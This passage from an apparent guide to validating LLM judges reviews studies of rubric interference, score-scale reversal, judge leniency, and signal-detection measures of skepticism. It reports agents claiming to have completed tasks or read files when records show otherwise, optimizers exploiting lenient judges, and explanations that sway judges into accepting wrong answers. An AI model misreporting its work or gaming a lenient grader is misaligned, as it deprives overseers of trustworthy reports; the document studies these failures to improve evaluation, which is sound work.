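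These figures are rough because the experiment used only a fifth of the benchmark. If that sample had the same mix as the whole, it contained only about 29 unmet coding criteria, and one changed verdict in the smallest category could move a judge's overall score by four points. Losses of 20 points or more are still too large to be due to chance. A likely reason for them is that the evidence for each criterion is scattered across a very long record, which the judge has to search again for every criterion.

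Grouping criteria can also change the evaluated model's score. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same answers from one small model. When the judges graded the whole checklist in one call and gave no reasons, GPT-4o found that the answers met 80% of the criteria and GPT-5.1 found 55%. When they graded the criteria in separate calls and gave reasons, the three judges' figures ranged from 62% to 74%. The shop should therefore validate its judge with the criteria grouped as they will be in use.

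### Reversing the answer or the criterion

A judge that follows the rubric should change its verdict when the answer stops meeting the criterion and when the criterion changes to require the opposite. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested both changes in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* because they suspected that a judge's verdicts depend partly on how a criterion is worded.

Their suspicion came from an experiment with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. They trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the answer. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are so demanding that most answers fail them, and many verdicts can then be predicted from the criterion and past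 verdicts.

Bagaria and colleagues took 500 conversations, each with one criterion. For each conversation, they had a small model, Mistral-7B, write one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, assessed the two answers separately and gave usable verdicts on 493 pairs.

| Judge's verdicts on the pair | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed only the answer meant to comply | 186 | 37.7% |
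| Passed only the answer meant to violate | 88 | 17.8% |
| Passed both | 107 | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 112 | 22.7% |

Tossing a coin for each answer would get 25% of the pairs right, so the judge's 37.7% is only a little better than chance. The judge got 186 of the 493 pairs right and 88 backwards, which gives (186 − 88) / 493, or 0.20, on the Δ scale used for planted faults, where a perfect judge scores 1.

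Some of the failures may come from badly made pairs, although Bagaria and colleagues looked over the answers by hand. Some HealthBench criteria also describe faults, so an answer can "meet" one by being too long, for example, and a small model writing or judging answers could easily get this backwards. Both models are far weaker than the judges most teams would now consider, so the table is more useful as a template for reporting the test than as an estimate of how current judges behave.

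In the opposite test, Mistral-7B reversed the criterion and the answer stayed the same. The judge changed its verdict as expected on 16.8% of 1,000 answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of a similar number written by Llama. These figures look worse than 37.7%, but nearly all the unchanged verdicts were fails under both versions of the criterion, which made up 82.4% of all verdicts for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama.

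When a judge fails a reply on both a criterion and its reversed version, this is an error only if the second is the exact negation of the first. For example, the negation of "the reply says that the boots must be unworn" is "the reply does not say that the boots must be unworn", and every reply meets exactly one of the two. A model asked to reverse the criterion might instead write "the reply says that worn boots are accepted". A reply that doesn't mention wear meets neither version, so a judge is right to fail it on both. Anyone running this test should have a person confirm that each reply meets exactly one version before counting the judge's errors.

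### Renumbering the score levels

When a judge gives scores, the rubric says what each number means. A judge may instead rely on the usual convention that higher numbers are better, or on a habit of giving fours. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing the numbers and leaving the descriptions alone, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent". They converted each reversed score back with

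converted score = lowest score + highest score − reversed score,

which is 6 minus the score on a five-point scale. If a judge considers a summary excellent, it should give 5 on the normal scale and 1 on the reversed one, and 6 − 1 is 5 again. If it gives 5 both times, the converted score is 1 and the two no longer match.

Some scores would differ even if the judge simply repeated the original task. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the normal rubric twice and calculated

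deficit = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal run and a converted reversed run.

The results on SummEval, a set of news summaries scored from 1 to 5, show why the subtraction matters.

| Judge | Two normal runs agree | Normal and reversed agree | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 points |
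| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 points |

Reversing the scale affected Gemma more than GPT-5.4, even though about 81% of each model's scores stayed equivalent after the reversal (middle column). Gemma almost always repeated its own scores on the normal scale, so the reversal accounts for most of its changes. GPT-5.4 repeated its scores less often even on the normal scale, and the reversal added few further changes.

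Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the deficit was above zero in 34 of 35 cases. In 30 of them it was above 2 points, the margin Kim and colleagues set for ordinary variation. Most judges had larger deficits when they scored a summary's coherence or relevance than when they checked its consistency with the source article. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a judge relies less on the numbers when it can check the criterion against a text, but they point out that safety, which has fairly explicit criteria, was among the worst affected categories on another benchmark.

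The deficit is the same whether a score changes from 5 to 4 or from 5 to 1. On a five-point scale, a 3 also stays a 3 after conversion, so a judge that gave everything a 3 would show no deficit. A scale on which 1 is best is unusual enough to confuse a person, so a judge with a moderate deficit may still apply a normally numbered rubric well. The test is most informative when a team is choosing between judges with similar human agreement, or when its own rubric uses an unconventional scale, such as severity levels where 1 is the most serious.

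As a remedy, Kim and colleagues score each item in both directions and average the results. On two benchmarks with human ratings, this raised the correlation with those ratings in 13 of 14 cases, by 0.003 to 0.040. The method needs twice as many scoring runs, and averaging any two scores reduces noise, so a fair baseline is the average of two normal runs.

### Whether the criterion scores explain the overall score

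Many rubrics ask for a score on each criterion and then an overall verdict. If the judge follows the rubric, the criterion scores should largely determine the overall one. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call the strength of this link schematic adherence. They fit a regression that predicts the overall score o from the k criterion scores f:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + βₖfₖ + error.

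The weights β show how much each criterion counts. Adherence is R², the share of the variation in overall scores that the regression explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average overall score).

They also fit a version with squares and products of the criterion scores, in case the judge combines the scores nonlinearly, and keep the higher of the two R² values.

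The judges compared answers to Arena-Hard questions on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict, all in one response.

| Judge | Variation in overall scores left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

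Feuer and colleagues conclude that these judges depart badly from their rubric. That seems right for DeepSeek-R1-32B, whose criterion scores explained almost none of the variation in its overall verdict. But the rubric also required the judge to consider how much each criterion should count for the type of question, so a judge following it would give correctness more weight on a maths problem and style more weight on a poem. A regression with one fixed set of weights treats this as unexplained variation, even though it follows the rubric. The software also recorded "no preference" whenever it couldn't read a verdict, which would further weaken the relationship between criterion scores and verdicts for judges whose output was harder to read.

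A high R² can also be misleading. If a judge gives accuracy, completeness and tone the same score, based on its general impression of a reply, those scores will predict the overall score perfectly even though the judge never assessed the individual criteria. Feuer and colleagues found signs of this in judges that scored five criteria, where most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93.

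Good answers tend to be good in several ways at once, so a correlation between the scores for different qualities doesn't show that the judge is confusing them. The shop can settle this by editing one quality at a time. If it makes a correct reply ruder without changing the facts, the tone score should fall and the accuracy score should stay the same.

If the rubric states how to combine the criteria, there is little reason to let the judge do it. Code can calculate the overall score from the criterion scores and the written weights, which removes this source of error. The regression is still useful for rubrics that deliberately leave the weighting to the judge, provided the team runs it separately for each type of question.

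### Many rules in one call

Some rubrics are long lists of rules, and breaking any one of them counts as a failure. The verdict on the whole list then follows from the verdicts on the single rules by simple logic. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, code "violated" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "not violated" as 0. A judge is consistent on an item if

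verdict on the whole ruleset = the largest of its verdicts on the single rules.

The shop might have three rules, and its judge might return these verdicts on a friendly reply that gives the 30-day limit but leaves out the condition about wear:

| What the judge assesses | Verdict | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "State the returns period correctly", alone | Not violated | 0 |
| "Mention every condition of return", alone | Violated | 1 |
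| "Be polite", alone | Not violated | 0 |
| All three rules in one call | Not violated | 0 |

The largest of the three single verdicts is 1, but the verdict on the whole set is 0. They can't both be right, and detecting this doesn't require a reference label.

Liao and colleagues ran this test on 500 conversations with six judges and 57 rules. The rules were a simplified version of the Model Spec, in which OpenAI publishes how its models should behave. The judges contradicted themselves on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules drawn at random, and on 40% to 80% with all 57.

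Part of that rise occurs because each added rule means another single-rule call that can produce a false report. If a judge wrongly reports a violation on 1% of single-rule calls, the chance of at least one false report over 57 independent calls is 1 − 0.99⁵⁷, or 44%. Even if the judge correctly found no violation when given all 57 rules at once, it would contradict its own single-rule verdicts on 44% of clean conversations. The rise therefore doesn't by itself show that judges get worse at reading long lists.

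Comparing verdicts rule by rule avoids this problem. Liao and colleagues had each judge list a verdict on every rule when given the full set, then compared these with its verdicts when given each rule alone. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of rules showed a statistically significant shift, almost always towards leniency. The judges' overall verdicts nearly always matched their lists, so they were combining the verdicts correctly but applying the individual rules differently.

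Many of the largest shifts were on style rules such as "be warm" and "be creative", where leniency may be an improvement. A judge that sees only "be creative" might fail a plain answer to a plain question, while one that also sees the other rules is reminded that plain answers are often fine. Liao and colleagues had no reference labels, so we can't tell from their figures which verdict was right.

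Some of their examples leave less room for doubt. On a project page, Liao and colleagues describe a user who felt "a bit buzzed" and asked whether to take over from a drunker driver. The assistant said yes. GPT-OSS-120B flagged this as breaking the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour when given only that rule. When given all 57 rules, it judged that the assistant was encouraging safe behaviour. In another conversation, an assistant told a parent to try melatonin on a 10-year-old for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as regulated medical advice only when given that rule alone.

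*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) studies the same problem with ordinary grading rubrics and calls it rubric interference: the verdict on one criterion depends on which others appear beside it. The paper sets out four tests, each of which keeps the answer and the target criterion fixed:

- Compare the verdict on a criterion alone with the verdict when the full list is present.
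- Compare a short list with a longer one that contains it.
- Put the same list in a different order.
- Add criteria that belong to some other conversation and have no bearing on this one.

Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of HealthBench criteria whether it judged them alone or in the full list, but all its verdicts matched on only 36% of answers. The second figure follows from the first. If about one verdict in nine changes and an answer has eight or nine criteria, only 34% to 38% of answers will have no changed verdicts. Random variation explains little of this, since the judges repeated their own verdicts at least 98% of the time.

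Reordering the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also disrupted scoring. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-14B gave the same scores after a reordering for only 26% of answers. Unlike the shifts that Liao and colleagues found, these went in both directions. In one example, using the full list of criteria raised an answer's score for comprehension from 3 to 4 and lowered its score for factual support from 3 to 2.

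### Remedies for interference

The obvious remedy is to judge one rule per call and combine the verdicts in code. This takes only three calls per item for the shop's three rules, but 57 calls for 57 rules, and the small chance of a false alarm on each call adds up, as shown above. Checking each reported violation a second time would reduce the false alarms but add a few more calls.

Having the judge work through every rule in a single call could be a lower-cost substitute. Liao and colleagues tested this by requiring a written verdict on each rule before the overall one. Contradictions became less common for three judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and more common for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5. The format may still be worth using, but only after it has been tested on the judge that will be used.

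Training worked better. Liao and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict on the full ruleset matched the one implied by its original single-rule verdicts. On new conversations, the share of contradictions fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model changed 36.4% of its full-ruleset verdicts but only 3.7% of its single-rule verdicts, so it had not reached agreement by distorting the single-rule verdicts.

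*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* trains a judge so that its analysis of each criterion in a full list resembles what it would write if given that criterion alone. On ResearchQA, the share of answers on which all of Qwen3-8B's verdicts matched rose from 22% to 59%. On HealthBench, the share for Qwen3-32B stayed at 36%.

Both kinds of training make the judge copy its own single-criterion verdicts, which can be wrong. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when it judged the HealthBench criteria together (77.3%) than separately (72.9%). Qwen3-32B agreed slightly more often when it judged them separately (83.0%) than together (81.5%). Training made Qwen3-8B more consistent but lowered its agreement with GPT-4.1 by 4 points on full lists of criteria. GPT-4.1 is only another judge, so these differences are weak evidence about accuracy.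 They still justify checking a retrained judge against human labels, because greater consistency might come with more errors.

### Telling a fault in the rubric from a fault in the model

When a judge departs from what its owner intended, the cause may be a rubric that doesn't say what the owner meant. Roy and colleagues give the example of a rubric that asks only for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers, which can lead a judge to reward a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window when the policy allows 30. Adding a criterion that requires the judge to compare the stated period with the policy would help, and replacing the judge might too.

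They check each criterion for five properties before blaming the model:

- It measures one behaviour. "Accurate and friendly" should be two criteria.
- Its scoring conditions don't contradict each other.
- The judge can assess it from the material it receives. Nobody can confirm a returns period without the policy.
- It describes high and low scores concretely enough to apply.
- It states when it applies. A rule about return conditions shouldn't count against a reply about shoe sizes.

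Roy and colleagues have three models vote on these properties. A person who knows the policy could check a short rubric for the same properties in about an hour, and would also notice when a criterion is clear but measures the wrong thing.

If a criterion is badly worded, capable judges from different companies should tend to misjudge the same items. On RuVerBench, the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on the coding records, while the other two tended to be too lenient. These mistakes seem to come from the tendencies of particular models rather than from badly worded criteria. But RuVerBench had already excluded the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, so a team's first draft of a rubric will probably produce more overlap.

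Human labels help to interpret the overlap, since people who can't agree on a criterion may be reading it differently.

| People applying the criterion | Judges from different families | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with each other | One judge differs from the people | That judge |
| Agree with each other | Several judges make the same mistake | An assumption that people share and the rubric doesn't state, or a weakness the models share |
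| Disagree | Disagree | The rubric, unless the question is truly open |
| Disagree | Agree with each other | The rubric, which the judges happen to read in the same way |

The last row is easy to miss because agreement between judges looks reassuring. Roy and colleagues tested how easily a response can earn a high score while breaking the intent of a criterion. One model wrote responses intended to do this, a judge scored them, and another model checked whether the high-scoring ones were violations. After the team rewrote the criteria to close the loopholes, the share of successful attempts fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement between judges barely changed (Krippendorff's alpha went from 0.531 to 0.519), so measuring agreement would not have revealed either the loopholes or the repair.

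To confirm whether the criterion or the judge is at fault, the team can rewrite the criterion and rerun the same judge, then restore the original wording and try a different judge. Liao and colleagues did something similar with their 57 rules. They kept the judge fixed while one program searched for conversations on which the rules were ambiguous and another rewrote the rules to resolve the ambiguity. The two best rewrites removed contradictions on 17.8% and 21.4% of new conversations and introduced them on 4.0%. Since retraining the judge had also helped, they concluded that the judge and the rules were both at fault.

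A judge's results can improve after a rewrite even if the new rubric is no better. Both rewritten rulesets ranked the rules and made exceptions to some. A judge has fewer chances to contradict itself when fewer rules apply, even if an exception now allows something the original rule was meant to forbid. Liao and colleagues say people should check every ruleset their program produces. For the shop, this means reading the replies whose verdicts changed and checking whether the returns policy allows them.

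## Skepticism towards claims in the work being graded

Even with a clear rubric, the judge must decide whether to believe what the work claims about itself. The shop's assistant might write "I've issued your refund" or "I have checked the current policy". A skeptical judge gives no credit for such claims when the evidence doesn't support them, but still passes sound work. For example, it passes the refund reply if the log of the assistant's actions contains the refund and fails it otherwise. A harsh judge might fail the reply in both cases, and its catch rate would be just as high.

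### Discriminability and the criterion

Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, separates skepticism from harshness. It assumes that the judge forms an impression of each item's quality and passes every item above some threshold. Good work makes a better impression than bad work on average, but the impressions overlap, so any threshold passes some bad work or rejects some good work.

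Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that good and bad work make, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. Both come from the judge's pass rates:

d′ = z(share of good work passed) − z(share of bad work passed)

c = −½ × [z(share of good work passed) + z(share of bad work passed)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(96%) is 1.75. A d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell good work from bad. A negative c means it leans towards passing work, and a positive c means it leans towards failing it.

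Suppose the shop's judge passes 96% of good replies and 75% of bad ones. The shop adds "be extremely strict" to the prompt, and the rates fall to 80% and 45%. The last row of the table shows what the shop hoped for.

| Judge | Good work passed | Bad work passed | d′ | c | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 96% | 75% | 1.08 | −1.21 | 0.21 |
| Stricter prompt | 80% | 45% | 0.97 | −0.36 | 0.35 |
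| A more skeptical judge | 96% | 45% | 1.88 | −0.81 | 0.51 |

The stricter prompt raised the catch rate from 25% to 55%, but d′ fell slightly. The judge became harsher and no more discerning.

Youden's J still rose, because for a given d′ it is highest when the criterion is neutral. The stricter prompt may therefore be worth using, as it preserves more of the difference between two assistants. But the shop could get a similar gain from the original judge by asking for scores and raising the pass mark. If the signal detection model's assumptions hold, that would bring J to about 0.41 without changing d′.

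The formulas assume that impressions of good and bad work are equally spread out, which may not be true. They also fail when a judge passes all or none of a group, because z is then infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number passed and 1 to the total. Anyone comparing published values of c should check the sign, since some papers count a rejection as the positive response.

Instructions seem to affect the criterion more than discriminability. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) varied the system prompts of 13 models and measured how they responded to safety-related requests. After accounting for other factors, the type of prompt explained about 29% of the remaining variation in the criterion and 8% of that in discriminability. The models were answering requests, not judging work, so the result is only suggestive for judges.

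In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton had GPT-OSS-120B rate explanations written by four models, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one telling it to be an "extremely harsh, but fair evaluator". The scores were lower and more spread out with the harsh prompt. On coherence, for example, the four models' averages ranged from 4.84 to 4.89 with the ordinary prompt and from 3.63 to 4.50 with the harsh one. Overton takes the wider spread as a sign of sharper distinctions, but there were no reference labels, so the new differences could equally be errors.

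### Lenient judges, old and new

Most of the 14 models in Jain and colleagues' 2025 study of feedback on student programs were lenient judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest catch rate, 53.5%, mainly because it was harsher. It also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%, and its d′ works out at 1.07, almost the same as the 1.08 of the shop's original judge, which is about as lenient as most of the other models.

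Jain and colleagues then tried to correct the leniency by combining judges. A majority vote of all 14 caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A minority veto, which marks feedback as invalid if at least four judges object, caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback, for a d′ of about 1.20. A veto by any single judge would have caught over 70% of the invalid feedback but also rejected more of the valid feedback. No voting rule could have caught the remaining quarter or so, because every judge accepted it.

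Their other remedy leaves the individual verdicts alone and corrects the overall pass rate. If a team knows the judge's error rates, it can reverse the formula for the measured pass rate:

estimated true share = (measured pass rate − false pass rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate).

Jain and colleagues used a regression anchored to human labels to estimate all the judges' error rates and all the systems' true shares of valid feedback together. The largest error in a system's estimated share was 17.6 percentage points for the worst single judge and 2.8 for the veto. The regression's error was 1.2 points when it was calibrated on five labelled systems. This comparison probably favours the regression, because each test used only the one remaining labelled system, so the 1.2 is an average of single errors, while the other two figures are the largest errors.

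The correction also magnifies noise. With a catch rate of 25% and a false alarm rate of 4%, an error of one point in the measured pass rate becomes nearly five points in the corrected estimate. The shop also can't use the correction to identify which refunds never happened.

Studies from 2026 show that leniency is still common, although it varies a lot between models:

- *OSReward* (2026) tests judges on the work of agents that operate a computer. Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku were among a smaller group that leaned towards strictness.
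- In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), LLaVA-Critic-R1 accepted 98.1% of good chart reproductions but also 90.6% of bad ones. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did much better, with about 75% of their verdicts correct.
- In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges scored answers higher than human experts did. GPT-5.4 was slightly stricter than the experts, by 1.1%. Grok 4.3 also had a small average bias, but only because large errors in both directions cancelled out.

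The most recent comparison, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026), covers ten models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The judges were given the correct answers and marked 600 answers to very hard exam questions. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, but they made different kinds of mistakes. On 124 items where nearly all the judges agreed, every mistake by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra was rejecting a correct answer, while every mistake by Gemini 3.7 Flash was accepting a wrong one.

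A longer, more detailed prompt reduced the share of errors that were false passes from 81% to 52%. Accuracy hardly changed, so the drop in false passes was mostly offset by a rise in false failures. The high accuracy should be read with caution, because most of the labels came from the judges' own majority verdict. The task also required little skepticism, because a judge that has the correct answer can compare it with the one given and ignore how confident the latter sounds.

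Leniency does more damage when a system learns from the judge's verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) points out that leniency is a consistent error, which an optimizer can exploit in a way that it can't exploit random errors.

### Announced and real completion

Agents make this problem worse because they report on their own actions. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls it "false success" when an agent says it has completed a task but the system's records show otherwise. The data come from tau2-bench, which simulates support desks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company and checks the final state of the database. Models from eight families failed 1,730 of 9,876 tasks, and in 616 of those failures the agent claimed success in its last message. The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

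Five judges read roughly 95 false successes and 105 real ones. Each gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level, which Advani converted into a failure score. Advani measured the judges' performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on the pass mark, so like d′ it measures discernment rather than strictness.

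| Judge | Full record | With a checklist | Without the closing message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.494 | 0.521 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.538 | 0.534 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.517 | 0.551 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.522 | 0.554 |

The highest value, 0.640, corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.5. The checklist required judges to verify five concrete signs of completion before answering, and on average it made no difference. Removing the agent's closing message helped four of the five judges, which suggests that the message had misled them. But with about 100 records in each group, most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance.

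These judges may have lacked information as well as skepticism. Advani labelled a failed task as a false success if the agent's last message contained phrases such as "has been processed" and no admission of failure. An agent that truthfully reported issuing a refund against company rules would get the same label, and the judge would have to know the correct outcome to catch the failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 0.576 to 0.632 when the prompt included the full task specification.

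Advani also ran judges on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps. The checklist raised GPT-4o's AUROC there from 0.394 to 0.537, the best result on AppWorld, and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.368 to 0.274. These figures measure how well a judge separates false successes from failures that the agent admitted. Both groups are failures, so a judge that correctly failed every record with equal confidence would score 0.5. The figures therefore don't measure whether a judge can tell completed tasks from tasks the agent only claimed to complete.

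A simple classifier trained on word patterns reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on unseen tau2-bench tasks. A team that could review only 10% of records would find 72% of the false successes with the classifier, compared with 13% with the best judge. But the classifier had learned from labelled examples of the same support desks. When Advani trained it on the airline desk and tested it on the shop desk, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.69, hardly better than the best judge's. All five judges are also well behind current models, so a team should repeat the test on its own candidates before ruling out a judge.

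### Fewer false passes without better judgment

In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried to use the rubric to reduce over-crediting, their term for passing failed work that reads well. In one of their cases, a booking tool returned the error "payment amount does not add up", the agent told the customer that the flight was booked, and the judge passed the agent's work.

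Their method starts with a generic rubric and a set of records with known outcomes. The judge grades the records, and a model reads the ones the judge got wrong and rewrites the rubric to correct those errors. After many rounds, the method keeps the rubric whose grades agree best with a separate set of outcomes. The final rubric required specific evidence, such as tool calls without errors and confirmation that the agent had fulfilled the request.

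On 52 failed runs from an earlier version of the support-desk benchmark, false passes fell from 9 to 6. That is a third fewer, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many. If only three items changed, they would all change in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

More worryingly, the judge passed only 2 of 10 successful runs with either rubric. It passed 20% of good work and 17% of bad work with the generic rubric, and 20% and 12% with the new one, so it couldn't usefully tell them apart with either. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so the method might work better with a stronger one. Quinn and colleagues argue that the false pass rate matters most, because a false pass means shipping a broken agent, while a false alarm only means a retry. Even if that is right, a low false pass rate is evidence of skepticism only if the judge also passes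 most of the sound work.

### What the judge can check

A judge can't verify a claim if the evidence is missing from its prompt. In a June 2026 example from *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), two frontier models scored an agent's answer at 0.85 or higher. The agent's log showed that it had never retrieved the document the answer depended on, and Flynt's scoring program gave the answer 0.

GroundEval compares the agent's log with a list of conditions that a person has reviewed, such as which sources the agent must open and which it may not use. One set of tests covers claims that something doesn't exist. If an agent says that nobody wrote a report on an incident, it gets full credit only if it searched the places where such a report would be, because otherwise it was guessing, even if its answer is true.

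Flynt argues that such a program should replace the judge, because code can check the conditions exactly once a team has written them down. This is persuasive for checking whether the agent opened the policy. Code can't as easily decide whether the policy supports what the agent then told the customer, so the shop would probably want both the program and the judge. A single case also doesn't show how often judges make this mistake.

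*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) also argues that reading text is not enough, because the record of an agent's work may not show its effects on files or running software. The judge has to inspect those directly. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) does this by splitting an agent's report into claims, running a check on each and keeping the results. On 445 records of agents working in a computer terminal, it was more accurate than the best judge that only read the record.

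A less demanding option is to collect the evidence in advance. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that claim to have read files they never opened. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, receives a measured list of the files whose contents reached the agent. The judge then only has to compare the agent's report with the list and decide whether the agent made a false claim, admitted that it had not read everything, or did not mention it.

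Another safeguard is to require quotations. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), the judge must support each rule it credits with a word-for-word quote from the agent's files, and a program cancels the credit if the quote isn't there. This stops the judge from inventing evidence, but the evidence it quotes may still be poor. The judge could quote the assistant's message "I've issued your refund" even if no refund was issued, so the shop should accept quotes only from its refund system's responses.

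More evidence can make a judge harsher without making it more accurate. In *AgentLTL* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro read the full tool records behind 1,917 answers and accepted 6.4% of them as supported by the evidence, while a programmatic check accepted 20.9%. The two agreed on 77.6% of answers, which means that both accepted only about 2.5%, and around 60% of the answers the judge accepted had failed the check. The judge was therefore applying a different standard. *AgentLTL* instead interprets the judge's lower acceptance rate as the result of applying all of the check's requirements and more, but in that case the two would have agreed on 85.5% of answers. Without human labels, we can't tell which standard was better.

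### Plausible explanations

An explanation can also sway a judge that has been given the evidence. In October 2026, Cai, Wang and colleagues tested this with 14 models that accept both images and text (*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*). The judges saw an image, a question about it and an answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. Of the answers, 84 were correct and 96 were incorrect. Each appeared alone and with various explanations by GPT-5.4 mini, so only the explanation changed.

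| | Incorrect answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges more willing to accept both correct and incorrect answers. On average, the criterion shifted clearly towards acceptance, by about 0.4, with no clear change in d′. The catch rate fell by about 13 points, but a team that tracked only accuracy would have missed this. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges also accepted more of the correct answers.

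Adding persuasive techniques to an ordinary justification had no further effect on the judges, but the content of the justification did matter. Generic text with no information about the item moved the judges slightly towards rejection, and an explanation from a different item moved them strongly towards it. So the judges were responding to apparent support for the specific answer.

The effect was largest in the open models. Among the six commercial models, GPT-5.4's catch rate fell from 35.4% to 27.1% with an ordinary justification, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 61.5% to 67.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 28.1% to 38.5%. Luna accepted more wrong answers on a second set of images, however, so its resistance may not be general. The judges also seem to have run with less reasoning than was available, because GPT-5.4 could answer only 58.9% of the questions itself, although Cai and colleagues had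 kept only questions that it solved with extended thinking. A team that plans to give its judge more reasoning should do the same when testing it.

Part of the problem may be that the judges often didn't know the answer. On 70 easier questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations lowered the catch rate less, from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to decide conservatively and having them answer the question before judging each helped on average. But the conservative instruction raised Gemma 3 12B's catch rate by 22.7 points and lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point.

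Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the opposite effect a month earlier. Five judges reviewed restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements, with customer reviews as evidence. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and a customer review always revealed the violation. The researchers added increasingly elaborate accounts of how the assistant had checked its work. In the most elaborate account, the assistant claimed to have re-examined the requirement that the recommendation broke.

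The judges caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, whatever the account said. But three of them began to reject more of the good ones. The table covers the version of the test in which each review named its restaurant.

| Judge | Good work rejected, no account | Good work rejected, most elaborate account |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 5% | 30% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 25% | 65% |

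Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 showed no significant change. Many of the mistaken rejections came from treating a requirement as broken because no review confirmed it was met. Qwen's confidence scores were about as high when it wrongly rejected good work as when it rightly accepted it, so they couldn't have flagged the errors.

When the reviews didn't name the restaurants, false alarms were even more common, and about 60% of the judges' stated reasons were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. This objection is reasonable, and the remedy is to label each review with the restaurant's name.

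The two studies' results probably differ because the claims were easier to check in the restaurant study. Its judges could read the contradiction in plain text, and their prompt warned them that the assistant was sometimes wrong. The image judges often couldn't settle the question, so the explanation influenced them more. The restaurant study doesn't show whether an account would hide a subtler error, because its judges caught nearly everything. A team therefore can't assume that confident accounts will push its judge in either direction.

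### Building the test

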